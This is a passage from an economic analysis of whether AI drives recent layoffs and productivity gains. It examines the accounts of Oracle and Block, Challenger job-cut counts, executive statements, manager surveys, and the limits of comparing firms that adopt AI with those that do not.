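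Oracle also says that demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. If so, the number of working data centers limits this revenue, and laying off people in sales or software development could not have raised it. AI contributes to Oracle's growth mainly as a product that customers want. Commentators who say that AI lets companies grow with fewer people usually mean that it makes a company's own staff more productive, and cloud infrastructure revenue is not evidence of that.

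The mix of businesses also affects how much of Oracle's revenue goes to staff. The combined costs of services, sales, research and administration, where pay is the largest cost, fell from 40 percent of revenue to 29 percent in a year. If Oracle had spent as many dollars on them as the year before, revenue growth would still have lowered the ratio to 31 percent. Growth therefore accounts for about 9 of the 11 percentage points, and lower spending for about 2. Nearly all the growth came from a business that needs many machines and relatively few people.

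These figures are shares of revenue, not value added, and the costs include more than pay. Even so, Oracle's labor share has probably fallen, mostly for a reason that does not require anyone to be paid less. When a farming country builds oil refineries, its labor share likewise falls even if every farm worker keeps the same job and wage.

### Did the rest of Oracle become more efficient?

The older businesses offer some support for the efficiency explanation. Excluding cloud infrastructure, Oracle's revenue was 3.3 percent higher in the August quarter than a year earlier, while its total staff was 13 percent smaller. Oracle therefore earned about 19 percent more of this revenue per employee. In its release for the quarter to February 2026, Oracle said that AI code generation let it build more software with fewer people.

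However, much of this revenue depends on work that Oracle's staff did years ago. Software support brought in 4.9 billion dollars in the August quarter, about two fifths of all revenue outside cloud infrastructure. It comes from customers who already run Oracle's databases and applications and pay for help and updates. According to the annual report, substantially all of them renew. Having fewer engineers would not make these customers leave within months.

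Research takes even longer to affect revenue. Oracle warns in its annual report that it may not receive significant revenue from its current research and development "for several years, if at all." A company could therefore dismiss a large part of its research staff, with or without AI to replace them, and see almost no effect on sales for a year or two. If AI is doing the work of the engineers who left Oracle, the evidence will be in the products the company sells in 2028 rather than in its 2026 revenue.

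The services business, which mostly sells consulting, is a better test because customers pay for the work soon after consultants do it. In the year to May, its revenue rose 10 percent and its costs fell 1 percent, raising its profit margin from 19 to 27 percent, as the efficiency reading predicts. But at constant exchange rates, employee costs fell by 54 million dollars while payments to outside contractors rose by 37 million, offsetting about two thirds of the saving on employees. Another 53 million in savings came from fewer customers failing to pay their bills. Nearly all of the higher profit came from the extra 510 million dollars of revenue, and the report does not show how much of that came from higher fees and how much from more work.

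The pattern of the cuts is also hard to reconcile with AI replacing one particular kind of worker. CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth* gives an earlier breakdown of the workforce from Oracle's filings, with 31 percent in research and development, 23 percent in services, 19 percent in sales and marketing, and 18 percent in cloud services and license support. By the end of May 2026, the shares were about 30, 24, 18 and 18 percent. AI was by then much better at programming than at selling to large companies. If the cuts had followed what AI could do, research should have shrunk much faster than sales, but each group's share fell by about one percentage point. Oracle may have hired AI engineers while dismissing other programmers, which would not be visible in these totals.

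### How much pay the cuts saved

Oracle does not publish its total pay bill, so any figure for the saving is an estimate. SmarterArticles' *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026) multiplies 21,000 jobs by $94,740, the pay of Oracle's median employee, to get about $2 billion a year. The blog calls this a crude illustration because nobody outside Oracle knows what the people who left earned.

In a rough check, Oracle's accounts fit reasonably well with an estimated saving of 2 billion dollars a year from the people who left. Compared with a year earlier, costs in the August quarter were 252 million dollars lower in sales and marketing, 90 million lower in research and 47 million lower in services, with no change in administration. Together that is 389 million a quarter, or about 1.6 billion a year. This total is net of raises and new hires, and it leaves out any saving among the people who run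 Oracle's cloud and support its software, because the rising cost of data centers hides it. If the people who left had cost 200,000 dollars each, more than twice the median, the saving would be 4.2 billion.

At 2 billion a year, Oracle saves about 0.5 billion a quarter, while its quarterly revenue grew by 4.4 billion. The two figures affect profit in different ways, because Oracle keeps the whole of a saving but has to pay for the computing it sells. Operating income rose by 2.45 billion dollars. The increase breaks down as follows:

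| Source of the rise in quarterly operating income | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue, less the higher cost of running cloud, software and hardware | 1.52 |
| Lower costs in services, sales, research and administration | 0.39 |
| Lower restructuring charges, mainly severance | 0.32 |
| Lower amortization of past acquisitions | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.45 |

Lower spending on staff explains about a sixth of the increase. A drop in severance costs explains nearly as much, but this reflects only when Oracle recorded those costs. It recorded 415 million dollars of restructuring costs in the August quarter of 2025 and 94 million a year later.

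Oracle also reports an operating profit that excludes restructuring, amortization and stock awarded to staff. On that measure its margin was 42 percent in both quarters. The share of revenue that Oracle saved on people went to running data centers. The excluded stock awards are part of employees' pay and were worth 1.13 billion dollars in the quarter, but that amount hardly changed, so it does not explain why the margin stayed the same.

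Net income for the full year rose from 12.4 to 17.1 billion dollars, but it is a worse guide to efficiency because the higher figure includes a pre-tax gain of 2.7 billion from selling a stake in the chip company Ampere.

Layoffs also cost money before they save any. Oracle's restructuring and other costs came to 1.84 billion dollars in the year to May, which is close to a full year of the estimated saving. The program's budget was up to 1.6 billion in March (Fortune, 2026) and later rose to 2.1 billion. Oracle then added about 700 million for further cuts, according to a note in its August quarterly report quoted by SmarterArticles, bringing the total to about 2.8 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts*, points out that two thirds of Oracle's staff work outside the United States, where laws set the timetable for many dismissals. Some of the cost and most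 of the savings from the latest round will therefore appear only in later accounts.

### Whether layoffs fund data centers

The Next Web's *Oracle's workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) describes Oracle as redirecting the cash saved by cutting 21,000 jobs into data centers. Many accounts of the 2026 layoffs make the same connection. It fits well with the view that income is shifting to capital, since money that once paid employees would now be buying assets for shareholders.

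The need to fund capital expenditure cannot be the main explanation for Oracle's layoffs, because the layoffs save too little. Oracle's capital expenditure was 55.7 billion dollars in the year to May, up from 21.2 billion the year before. An annual saving of 2 billion would cover less than 4 percent of it. In the August quarter, capital expenditure reached 28.5 billion, and a quarter's saving of 0.5 billion would cover less than 2 percent. Even the high estimate of 4.2 billion a year would cover only about two weeks of spending at that rate.

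Oracle has drawn cash from investors and customer prepayments as well as its regular business. In the year to May, its operations brought in 32.0 billion dollars, and it raised 42.7 billion by selling bonds and 5.0 billion by selling preferred stock. In the August quarter, it sold 19.9 billion dollars of new common shares. Customers also paid 11.4 billion in advance that quarter, nearly half of its operating cash for the period, under contracts that amount to lending Oracle the money. Oracle (2026) reports in its year-end release that customers have prepaid for or supplied 75 billion dollars of hardware.

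The figures do support a more modest claim, that savings from Oracle's layoffs can cover much of the interest on the loans for its data centers, though not the cost of the data centers themselves. Oracle borrowed most of the money it needed. Its interest expense was 0.5 billion dollars higher in the August quarter than a year earlier, which is about 2 billion a year, or roughly the estimated saving on pay. At 5.7 percent, the rate on Oracle's ten-year bonds from early 2026, 2 billion dollars a year covers the interest on 35 billion of debt.

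SmarterArticles reports that the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 to the last grade above speculative, or "junk", saying it had underestimated how much the AI business would need to invest. A company in that position benefits from lower running costs even when the savings are small compared with what it spends on building. Oracle's annual report says that investment in cloud services offset some of the savings from the cuts.

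Money is interchangeable, though, so no document can show that a particular dollar of former pay went to a particular lender. The claim that layoffs fund data centers is true if Oracle would have built fewer of them without the cuts. Oracle easily raised 20 billion dollars from shareholders in a single quarter, so a shortage of 0.5 billion probably would not have stopped it from building them.

### Why the cost of a build-out arrives late

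Oracle made capital expenditures of 28.5 billion dollars in one quarter, more than four times its operating income for that quarter. It still reported a profit because it will deduct most of that money as depreciation in later years.

Suppose a company earns 50 a year before depreciation and starts buying servers for 60 a year. Each batch lasts six years, so the company deducts 10 a year for it. In the first year, it reports a profit of 40 although it spent 10 more than it earned. In the second year it deducts for two batches and profit falls to 30, and in the third it falls to 20. If the company then stops buying, its cash flow recovers immediately, but profit stays at 20 until the first batch is fully written off. During the years of buying, profit is therefore highest in the first. For a data center under construction, the deductions begin even later, because depreciation starts only when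 the equipment is ready for use.

Oracle is early in this process. Its depreciation was 3.16 billion dollars in the August quarter, about a ninth of capital expenditure, but it is rising quickly. Annual depreciation rose from 1.5 billion dollars in fiscal 2021 to 3.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to edgar.tools' *ORACLE CORP*, and the August quarter alone equaled more than four fifths of the fiscal 2025 total.

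Oracle's property and equipment stood at 127.8 billion dollars at the end of August. At its latest rate of depreciation, Oracle would take about ten years to write all of it off. That is a long time for AI servers, but the total also includes land, buildings and equipment not yet in use, which are the main reason the period is so long. If the whole amount had an average life of six years, for example, depreciation would be 21.3 billion a year. That is 2.2 billion a quarter more than Oracle now deducts, or about a third of its operating income.

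This does not make the reported profit false, because depreciation is meant to set the cost of a machine against the sales it helps to make, and Oracle's new servers will bring in revenue when customers start using them. At the end of August, Oracle had 664 billion dollars of signed contracts for work it had not yet delivered. The reported profit will prove too high only if the servers earn less or become obsolete sooner than expected. Both are real possibilities. S&P noted that one customer, OpenAI, accounted for about half of the 638 billion dollars of contracts that Oracle held in May.

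Oracle's operating income before depreciation rose 76 percent over the year, compared with 57 percent after depreciation. The first figure is closer to the gross measure of capital income, and it includes money that Oracle will need just to replace its equipment. Shareholders' gain so far is mostly a claim on future profits. As a group, they received 1.6 billion dollars in dividends in the August quarter and paid 19.9 billion for new shares.

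The delay can also inflate profits across the technology industry. If a chip company makes servers for 20 and sells them to a cloud company for 60, it records a profit of 40 right away, while the cloud company deducts only 10 in the first year. Together, they report a profit of 30 that year even if nobody ever rents the servers. If nobody does, their combined result over six years is a loss of 20, the cost of making the servers. Record profits across several technology companies during a building boom are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting gain to capital than they appear.

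### Block and the case for efficiency

Most of these complications do not apply to Block. It cut a far larger share of its workforce than Oracle did and attributed the cut to AI, and a surge in demand for computing does not explain its sales. If a payments company can run the same services with about half the people, its output per worker has risen a great deal.

The usual measure of Block's sales is gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sells, such as fees to card networks and banks. Gross profit is closer than revenue to value added because it leaves out most of the money that Block only passes on. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's results call, gross profit was 2.66 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025, up 18 percent from a year earlier. Adjusted operating income was 480 million dollars, or 18 percent of gross profit. In November, SiliconANGLE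 (2025) reported that Block expected gross profit of 10.24 billion dollars for all of 2025.

All of these figures date from before the cut and show that Block was already growing fast with its old workforce. At its investor day, Block (2025) cited analysts' forecasts for 2026 of about 15 percent growth in gross profit and an adjusted operating margin of 20 percent or more. Forecasts made before a layoff are a rough guide to what would have happened without it, and few companies provide even that. If Block grows by 15 percent in 2026, it will have matched what analysts expected when it had nearly twice the staff. That would be good evidence that Block could manage without the dismissed workers, at least for a time, but no evidence that dismissing them produced growth.

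In its shareholder letter for the first quarter of 2026, Block (2026) said that it beat its guidance and that AI had become more central to how it operates. The cut came in February, partway through the quarter, so Block earned much of that gross profit with its old workforce. The result shows that the layoffs did not immediately disrupt the business. But payment services keep running for a long time on software that engineers have already written, so, as with Oracle, the result comes too early to show that AI can do the work of the people laid off.

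The effect of the cut should be clearest in the margin. Suppose, for illustration, that the people who left had cost Block 1 billion dollars a year. That is about a tenth of annual gross profit, so the margin would rise from 20 to about 30 percent even if Block served no more customers. Both readings would then be partly right. Block would be more productive because it would need fewer hours of work for each payment, but shareholders would at first receive the whole gain. Merchants would share in it only if competition forced Block to lower its fees.

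Block's accounts show some sign of that kind of pressure. Block (2025) reported that in the third quarter of 2025, the value of payments through Square, its service for merchants, grew 12 percent while Square's gross profit grew 9 percent. Square therefore earned almost 3 percent less gross profit on each dollar it processed. The growth in gross profit understates growth in the quantity of payments, although the value of payments also rises when shops raise their prices.

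Block's faster growth came from Cash App, its consumer service. Lending helps explain why headcount may be a poor guide to Block's capacity. Loan originations in one of its lending lines rose 134 percent over the year. A lender can double its loans without doubling its staff, with or without AI, as long as it has the money to lend and borrowers repay. Some of the income from lending is a return for supplying that money and taking the risk, so it would raise revenue per employee even if no one at Block worked differently.

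At the investor day, Block credited much of its improvement since 2022 to "functionalization", which broadly means organizing staff by function, such as engineering or design, across the company instead of separately in each business. It said it expected to find more efficiencies. A company that had been finding savings this way for three years may have had more staff than it needed before AI tools became capable. Cutting surplus staff would raise output per worker just as much as replacing staff with AI would, and the accounts would look the same.

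### One company's AI revenue is another company's cost

When an AI company's revenue grows, its customers' spending on its products grows by the same amount. Anthropic had revenue of 17 billion dollars and an operating loss of 567 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. Some of that revenue came from individuals, but a business that pays for AI models is buying an input, which lowers its value added unless it produces more or spends less on other inputs.

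In a simplified example, a bank has value added of 100, of which 60 goes to staff and 40 is profit. It then buys AI services for 10, cuts its pay bill by 12 and serves the same customers at the same prices. Its value added falls to 90, its pay bill falls to 48, and its profit rises to 42. The AI developer has new revenue of 10 and spends 8 of it on computing from a cloud company, which buys nothing from other companies.

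| | New revenue | Value added before | Value added after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| AI developer | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Cloud company | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 100 | 100 |

The technology companies report 18 of new revenue, but they and the bank together produce only as much as the bank did alone. The income is divided differently, with the bank's staff losing 12, its owners gaining 2, and the other 10 going to the staff, owners and lenders of the two technology companies. If the bank had used the same AI to serve more customers, bringing in another 15 of revenue with no other new inputs, total value added would have risen to 115. The technology companies' accounts would be the same in both cases, so the difference would appear only in the bank's accounts.

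Anthropic's loss also shows that AI revenue does not always become profit for the company that earns it. Anthropic spent about 17.6 billion dollars to earn its 17 billion, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A large part of what its customers paid therefore went to data center owners, who have to pay for chips, electricity and interest. The income is moving toward capital, but it passes through a chain of companies, and the AI developer's accounts alone would show capital losing money.

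Accounting rules exaggerate the difference in profit between AI developers and the cloud companies that supply them. A developer generally deducts the cost of training a model when it does the work, even if it will sell the model for another year. A cloud company spreads the cost of its servers over the years it uses them. During a boom, this makes the gap between their profits look wider than it would if both treated their spending the same way.

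### Rivals, customers and the missing comparison

Some of the growth in these accounts came from taking business from other companies. Block said that Square was gaining market share among restaurants, larger merchants and sellers outside the United States in late 2025, but its accounts don't show what its competitors lost.

Similarly, a cloud company's revenue can grow when customers rent computing they used to do themselves. Oracle attributes its falling software revenue to customers moving from their own computers to the cloud. When a hospital closes its server room and rents computing from Oracle, Oracle's cloud revenue rises, but the hospital was already doing much of that computing itself. If the hospital also dismisses the technicians who ran the server room, the job losses appear in the hospital's accounts, not Oracle's. Oracle's revenue per employee rises, though this may have little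 to do with how productive its employees are.

Oracle's accounts do not show why it cut jobs either. Cyprus Mail reports that its annual filing lists management and product changes, performance, strategic shifts and acquisitions among the reasons for changes in its workforce. In its August quarterly report, Oracle says its restructuring plan includes adopting AI "across certain functions". It divides its restructuring costs by line of business, as CRN reports, but not by whether AI replaced the job.

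The most important thing missing from the accounts is how the same company would have performed without AI, or without the layoffs. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue would probably have been about the same with 21,000 more staff, because data center capacity limited it. With a larger workforce, its software business might have kept more customers, or it might only have cost more to run. Finding out which requires comparing Oracle with similar companies that made different decisions, and no single company's accounts allow that.

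## What companies say about why they cut jobs

Company accounts do not record why jobs were cut, so most claims about AI and layoffs rest on what employers say. The best-known tally comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the cuts that US-based employers have announced, using company statements, press reports and the notices employers file before large layoffs. It sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gave, and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

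### What the Challenger counts contain

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 692,510 announced job cuts from January to November 2026, including 75,321 in November. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000* (2026), which draws on the same month's full report, gives 142,393 cuts attributed to AI for the year, or about 21 percent of the total, including 20,992 in November.

The monthly figures vary widely. Those for May and June come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for each month.

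| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly totals move this much because a few large announcements dominate them, not because AI's usefulness changed between October and November. Fortune (2025) noted that the series is known for volatility. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company based in Ohio, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest total since at least 2012, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both figures. If so, the November count includes cuts planned over several years.

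Procter & Gamble also named AI as only one of its reasons for cutting jobs. Challenger counts each plan under a single cause, even when the plan has several.

AI's share of job cuts has risen sharply since 2025, partly because cuts for other reasons have fallen. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, which was under 5 percent of the total. That number has since grown by 160 percent, while cuts for all other reasons have halved, including a 92 percent drop in government cuts. If those other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would be about 11 percent instead of 21.

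An announced job cut also does not always lead to a lost job. The employer may cancel the plan, carry it out abroad, or meet its target by not replacing people who leave. It may also be hiring elsewhere in the company at the same time. The count of announced cuts omits dismissals that small employers never announce and vacancies that companies leave unfilled because software can do the work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, layoffs and discharges averaged about 1.7 million a month in 2025. Announced cuts attributed to AI have averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, less than 1 percent of the 2025 layoff figure.

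Announced job cuts also can't be subtracted from the monthly jobs figures. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports the change in total employment after hiring, firing, quitting and retirement. Most of the workers covered by November's announcements were still in their jobs that month.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the spring that the money for the eliminated roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves (CBS News, 2026). Layoffs attributed to AI can therefore include two kinds of cuts, and only the first is a productivity gain from AI. In the first, software does the work of the person who left, and the company produces as much with fewer people. In the second, the company drops the work, or asks the remaining staff to take it on, because it wants to spend the money on AI.

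### Three companies, three explanations

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025. Its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, told staff that the company was removing layers of management and shifting resources to its biggest bets. She also called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were about culture, meaning the layers that had built up as Amazon grew, and not really about money or even AI, at least not yet. In June he had told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

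These statements are compatible, but they support different conclusions. Removing surplus managers raises output per worker without AI. If the biggest bets are AI data centers and products, spending on AI competes with payroll for money, and AI is not necessarily doing the staff's work. Of the three statements, only Jassy's June forecast was about machines taking over tasks, and it concerned the future. Amazon cut about 16,000 more jobs in January 2026 while it expanded its investment in AI. People Matters, a human resources publication, notes that direct causal links between job cuts and AI investment are often difficult to establish.

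In July 2025, after Microsoft announced about 9,000 layoffs, its president, Brad Smith, said that productivity gains from AI were not the main factor, but that heavy capital spending put pressure on operating costs. As depreciation on new data centers rises, a company that wants to keep its profit margin has to hold down other costs, and pay is the largest one that management can change quickly. Oracle's accounts suggest that savings on pay cover only a small part of data center construction costs, but they can still noticeably affect the margin.

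Smith's explanation deserves some weight because it ran against one of Microsoft's commercial interests. The company sells AI assistants to businesses, and it could have advertised them by saying they let it operate with 9,000 fewer people. Microsoft had announced about 6,000 layoffs in May 2025, but it had 228,000 employees at the end of June, the same number as a year before, because it had hired roughly as many people as it lost.

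Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made the most specific claim. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast around the start of September 2025 that he had reduced the customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling much of the work. Many headlines described this as 4,000 layoffs. Salesforce then said that its staff were handling fewer support cases, that it no longer needed to replace support workers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of others into sales, professional services and other work.

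Salesforce's support department became much smaller, but the company dismissed fewer than 4,000 people, and outsiders cannot tell how many fewer. Those who moved to other departments stayed on the payroll and did other work. This is better for the company's output than a layoff, though it may change little about its labor share. Benioff also had a reason to tell the story, since AI agents were the product he most wanted to sell.

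### Reasons to credit AI, and reasons not to

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. Regulators had earlier used the term for companies that exaggerate their use of AI to attract investors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were wrongly blaming AI for their layoffs, although he also expected AI to displace some jobs.

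Companies have a motive to credit AI for job cuts, because it makes them sound modern and efficient. Saying they hired too many people would mean admitting a mistake, and blaming weak demand would warn shareholders about future sales. Block's share price jumped when it announced its cuts. For companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, the announcement also serves as marketing.

Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in job cuts. Staff who think they are training their replacements may resist new tools or leave. Customers may worry about service, and unions and legislators may scrutinize the cuts. An executive who expects a hostile reaction therefore has good reason to cite culture or excess management layers, even if AI played a part. Companies could overstate or understate AI's role, and which they do probably depends on the audience.

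New York State generally requires private employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give 90 days' notice of a large layoff. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation is a reason, and those who say yes must specify the technology. Nearly a year later, Bloomberg reported that none of the employers that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had said yes.

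This does not prove that no one in New York lost a job to AI. Ticking the box brings an employer no benefit and may attract press coverage. The box also covers a narrower set of cases than Challenger's count. A company can tell investors that it is reorganizing around AI and truthfully tell New York that no machine is taking over the particular jobs on the form. But no employer ticked the box during a year in which employers nationwide attributed tens of thousands of cuts to AI. This suggests that many of those employers meant a change of priorities or a plan for later, rather than software that was already doing the work.

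### Over-hiring and interest rates

The main rival explanation for the technology layoffs is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Online sales and remote work boomed in 2020 and 2021, and borrowing was very cheap. Microsoft's workforce grew by more than a third, from 163,000 in June 2020 to 221,000 in June 2022. When Salesforce cut about a tenth of its staff in January 2023, Benioff said it had hired too many people. Two and a half years later, he said it needed fewer because of AI.

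The timing of the first wave of layoffs supports the over-hiring explanation. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in early November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which shows that technology companies could cut jobs on a large scale without AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) still listed the correction after the pandemic hiring boom among the causes of that month's cuts, alongside AI, weaker spending and rising costs. CFO Dive reported that private employers cited cost-cutting most often that month and AI second.

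Rising interest rates also help explain the job cuts. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to over 5 percent in the summer of 2023. Higher rates reduce what a distant profit is worth today, so a project that might pay off in eight years becomes harder to justify, as does the team working on it. This most affects companies that depend on loans or new investors. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for cuts at a company like Microsoft, which has large profits of its own.

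Over-hiring becomes a less convincing explanation as the years pass, because companies that had too many people in 2022 have since had several rounds of layoffs to correct it. It also does not obviously explain why insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, the most Challenger has recorded for them in any month. Over-hiring and AI can also both contribute to the same layoffs. A company may have carried surplus staff for years until AI tools gave it a reason to review who did what and an acceptable way to explain the resulting cuts. As with Block, outsiders cannot tell from the accounts how many of the jobs cut were surplus and how many were taken over by AI.

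### What managers report in surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because managers who answer in confidence aren't trying to support the share price. Surveys also cover companies that never make the news.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025. The researchers asked how much AI had changed revenue, employment and other results in 2025 and how much it would change them in 2026. Executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5 percent", and the researchers used each band's midpoint. Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles at their company, 44 percent described some replacement, and the rest were unsure.

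Weighted to represent the economy, the executives' answers implied that AI would reduce employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4 percent, with a margin-of-error range of about 262,000 to 741,000. Large firms expected to shrink and small ones to grow slightly. The estimate forecasts a net change, so it is not strictly comparable with Challenger's 142,393 announced cuts. But if the executives were roughly right, most of AI's effect on employment comes from jobs that companies leave empty without announcing it.

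The survey measured productivity in two ways. The researchers first calculated the implied growth in revenue per employee by subtracting the change in employment that each executive attributed to AI from the change in revenue. On this measure, AI raised productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025 and would raise it by about 1.8 percent in 2026. When asked directly about output per worker, the executives reported larger gains of roughly 2 percent for 2025 and 3 percent for 2026.

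Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, because staff work faster at once but a better product takes time to bring in sales. The direct answers for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026, which is consistent with a lag of about a year. But the 2026 figures were forecasts, so the match shows only that executives expected revenue to catch up. The gap may instead exist because executives overrate tools they chose, or because the time employees save never becomes extra output. It could also exist because competition passed a real gain on to customers through lower prices.

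The implied measure uses revenue, so it mixes quantity with price and does not deduct what companies pay for AI. Omitting that cost makes little difference for the typical firm in the survey, since median planned AI spending for 2026 was $357 per employee at small firms and $258 at large ones.

Firms that rated product development as a very important reason for investing in AI expected an implied productivity gain in 2026 about 1.2 percentage points higher than other firms in their sector. Those that wanted to reach or serve customers better expected 1.1 points more, while firms that wanted to reduce labor costs expected no clear extra gain. These results reflect what executives said, not an experiment, and a measure based on revenue naturally favors firms that are pursuing revenue. Still, if cutting staff were the main way that AI raised productivity, the firms trying to reduce labor costs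 should have expected larger gains than others, since having fewer workers automatically raises the measure.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026), a separate survey across several countries, found that over 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. About half of the 1.4 percent productivity gain they expected would therefore come from higher output and half from fewer jobs (the figures are rounded). Their employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

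S&P Global (2026) found more negative results for the recent past. The share of businesses that had cut staff because of AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. This figure compares numbers of firms, so it does not mean that jobs fell by 5 percent. When asked what they wanted from AI, 64 percent of companies named more efficient processes and only 24 percent named a smaller headcount, though a company that aims for efficiency can still end up with fewer people.

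### Falling revenue and the temptation to cite AI

If managers blame AI for hiring cuts that weak sales would have caused anyway, firms with falling revenue should report larger effects of AI on hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a survey that could help test this. Between June and August 2026, it asked managers at German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, by post and online, how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Of 11,748 firms contacted, 1,435 gave usable answers. Most expected no effect, but 31 percent expected AI to reduce hiring of entry-level staff, while 5.5 percent expected AI to increase it. For experienced staff, the figures were 25 and 10 percent.

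Of the 129 firms whose revenue had fallen in the latest quarter and which expected a further fall, 42 percent thought AI would reduce entry-level hiring, and 15.5 percent expected a substantial reduction. Among firms with neither steady growth nor steady decline, the figures were 28.5 percent and 5.6 percent. The difference in average answers remained after Rost and Stephany controlled for industry and firm size.

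This pattern could arise because managers confuse the effects of AI with those of poor business, even when they are answering a questionnaire rather than addressing investors. It could also arise because struggling firms really do turn to AI sooner to save money. Rost and Stephany did not plan this comparison in advance, and they caution that revenue trends may reflect many other differences between firms.

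About 40 percent of the 150 growing firms also expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, nearly as large a share as among the declining firms. Another 11 percent expected AI to increase it, compared with 4.5 percent of the middle group. On average, the growing firms' answers did not differ clearly from the middle group's. Falling sales therefore cannot fully explain why managers expect AI to replace junior hires. A sizable minority of firms expect to sell more but recruit fewer beginners because of AI, which is the pattern behind the headlines about technology companies. These figures cover only whether managers expect hiring to rise or fall, not the number of jobs affected.

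In an experiment in the same study, Rost and Stephany asked a randomly chosen half of the managers about extra work that was standardized, such as data maintenance, and the other half about extra entry-level work that required judgment. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers asked about standardized work rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring someone at 3.2 on average, and the other group's average was about half a point lower. The situation was hypothetical, but managers evidently distinguish between types of work when asked about specific tasks.

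Layoff announcements rarely specify what work AI has changed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labor data company Lightcast that employers citing AI in their plans should name that work. This is also a sensible test for outsiders to apply. Salesforce's claim about customer support passes it, and someone with access to the company's records could compare cases closed, waiting times and contractor bills before and after the change. Amazon's phrase about its biggest bets is useful evidence of where management wants to spend, but it doesn't identify a task that a machine took over, so it gives no reason to credit AI with any of the company's revenue growth.

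## Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Economists estimate how a company would have performed without AI by using a panel, which follows many firms over several years. Suppose a firm buys AI tools in 2023 and its revenue per employee is 12 percent higher by 2025. Part of that rise may come from higher prices, a growing market or a better manager. If similar firms without AI raised their revenue per employee by 9 percent over the same period, the remaining 3 percentage points are an estimate of AI's contribution. This method is called difference-in-differences.

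Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not gives a correct estimate of AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to.

### Which firms adopt first, and when it pays

Firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms before they start using it. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched OpenAI's account records to the finances of American public companies. The median company with a ChatGPT Enterprise account had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees in 2024, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median company without one. Companies with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to go on to adopt, even after the researchers adjusted for size, capital and industry.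 A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore show that adopters were more productive even if the software had no effect. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, but this finding makes it harder to credit OpenAI's product with its customers' success.

Firms that use AI may differ from firms that do not in other ways that affect growth, a problem called selection. Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences, such as size or quality of management, but not of differences that change over time. A firm that has a good year has money to experiment with AI, and one that expects to grow may buy AI tools for the staff it plans to hire. In both cases, growth or the expectation of it leads to adoption, which is called reverse causality. Measuring AI use a year before the results only partly solves this, because firms may adopt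 AI in expectation of a good year.

Timing causes a separate problem, because a firm usually invests in AI before it benefits. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and value added of 70. It assigns five people to organize its data and train colleagues, so the other 95 produce 66.5 and value added per employee falls 5 percent. The next year, all 100 are back at work and each produces 8 percent more than originally, which raises value added to 75.6. Economists call this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. In a study that ended after the first year, AI would appear to have made the firm less productive.

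Accounting adds to the dip because the firm deducts the five people's pay immediately and records no asset, even though they were building something that will last for years. In a 2025 working paper from the US Census Bureau, cited in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, McElheran and colleagues found that productivity fell before it rose when firms adopted AI.

### The largest American companies

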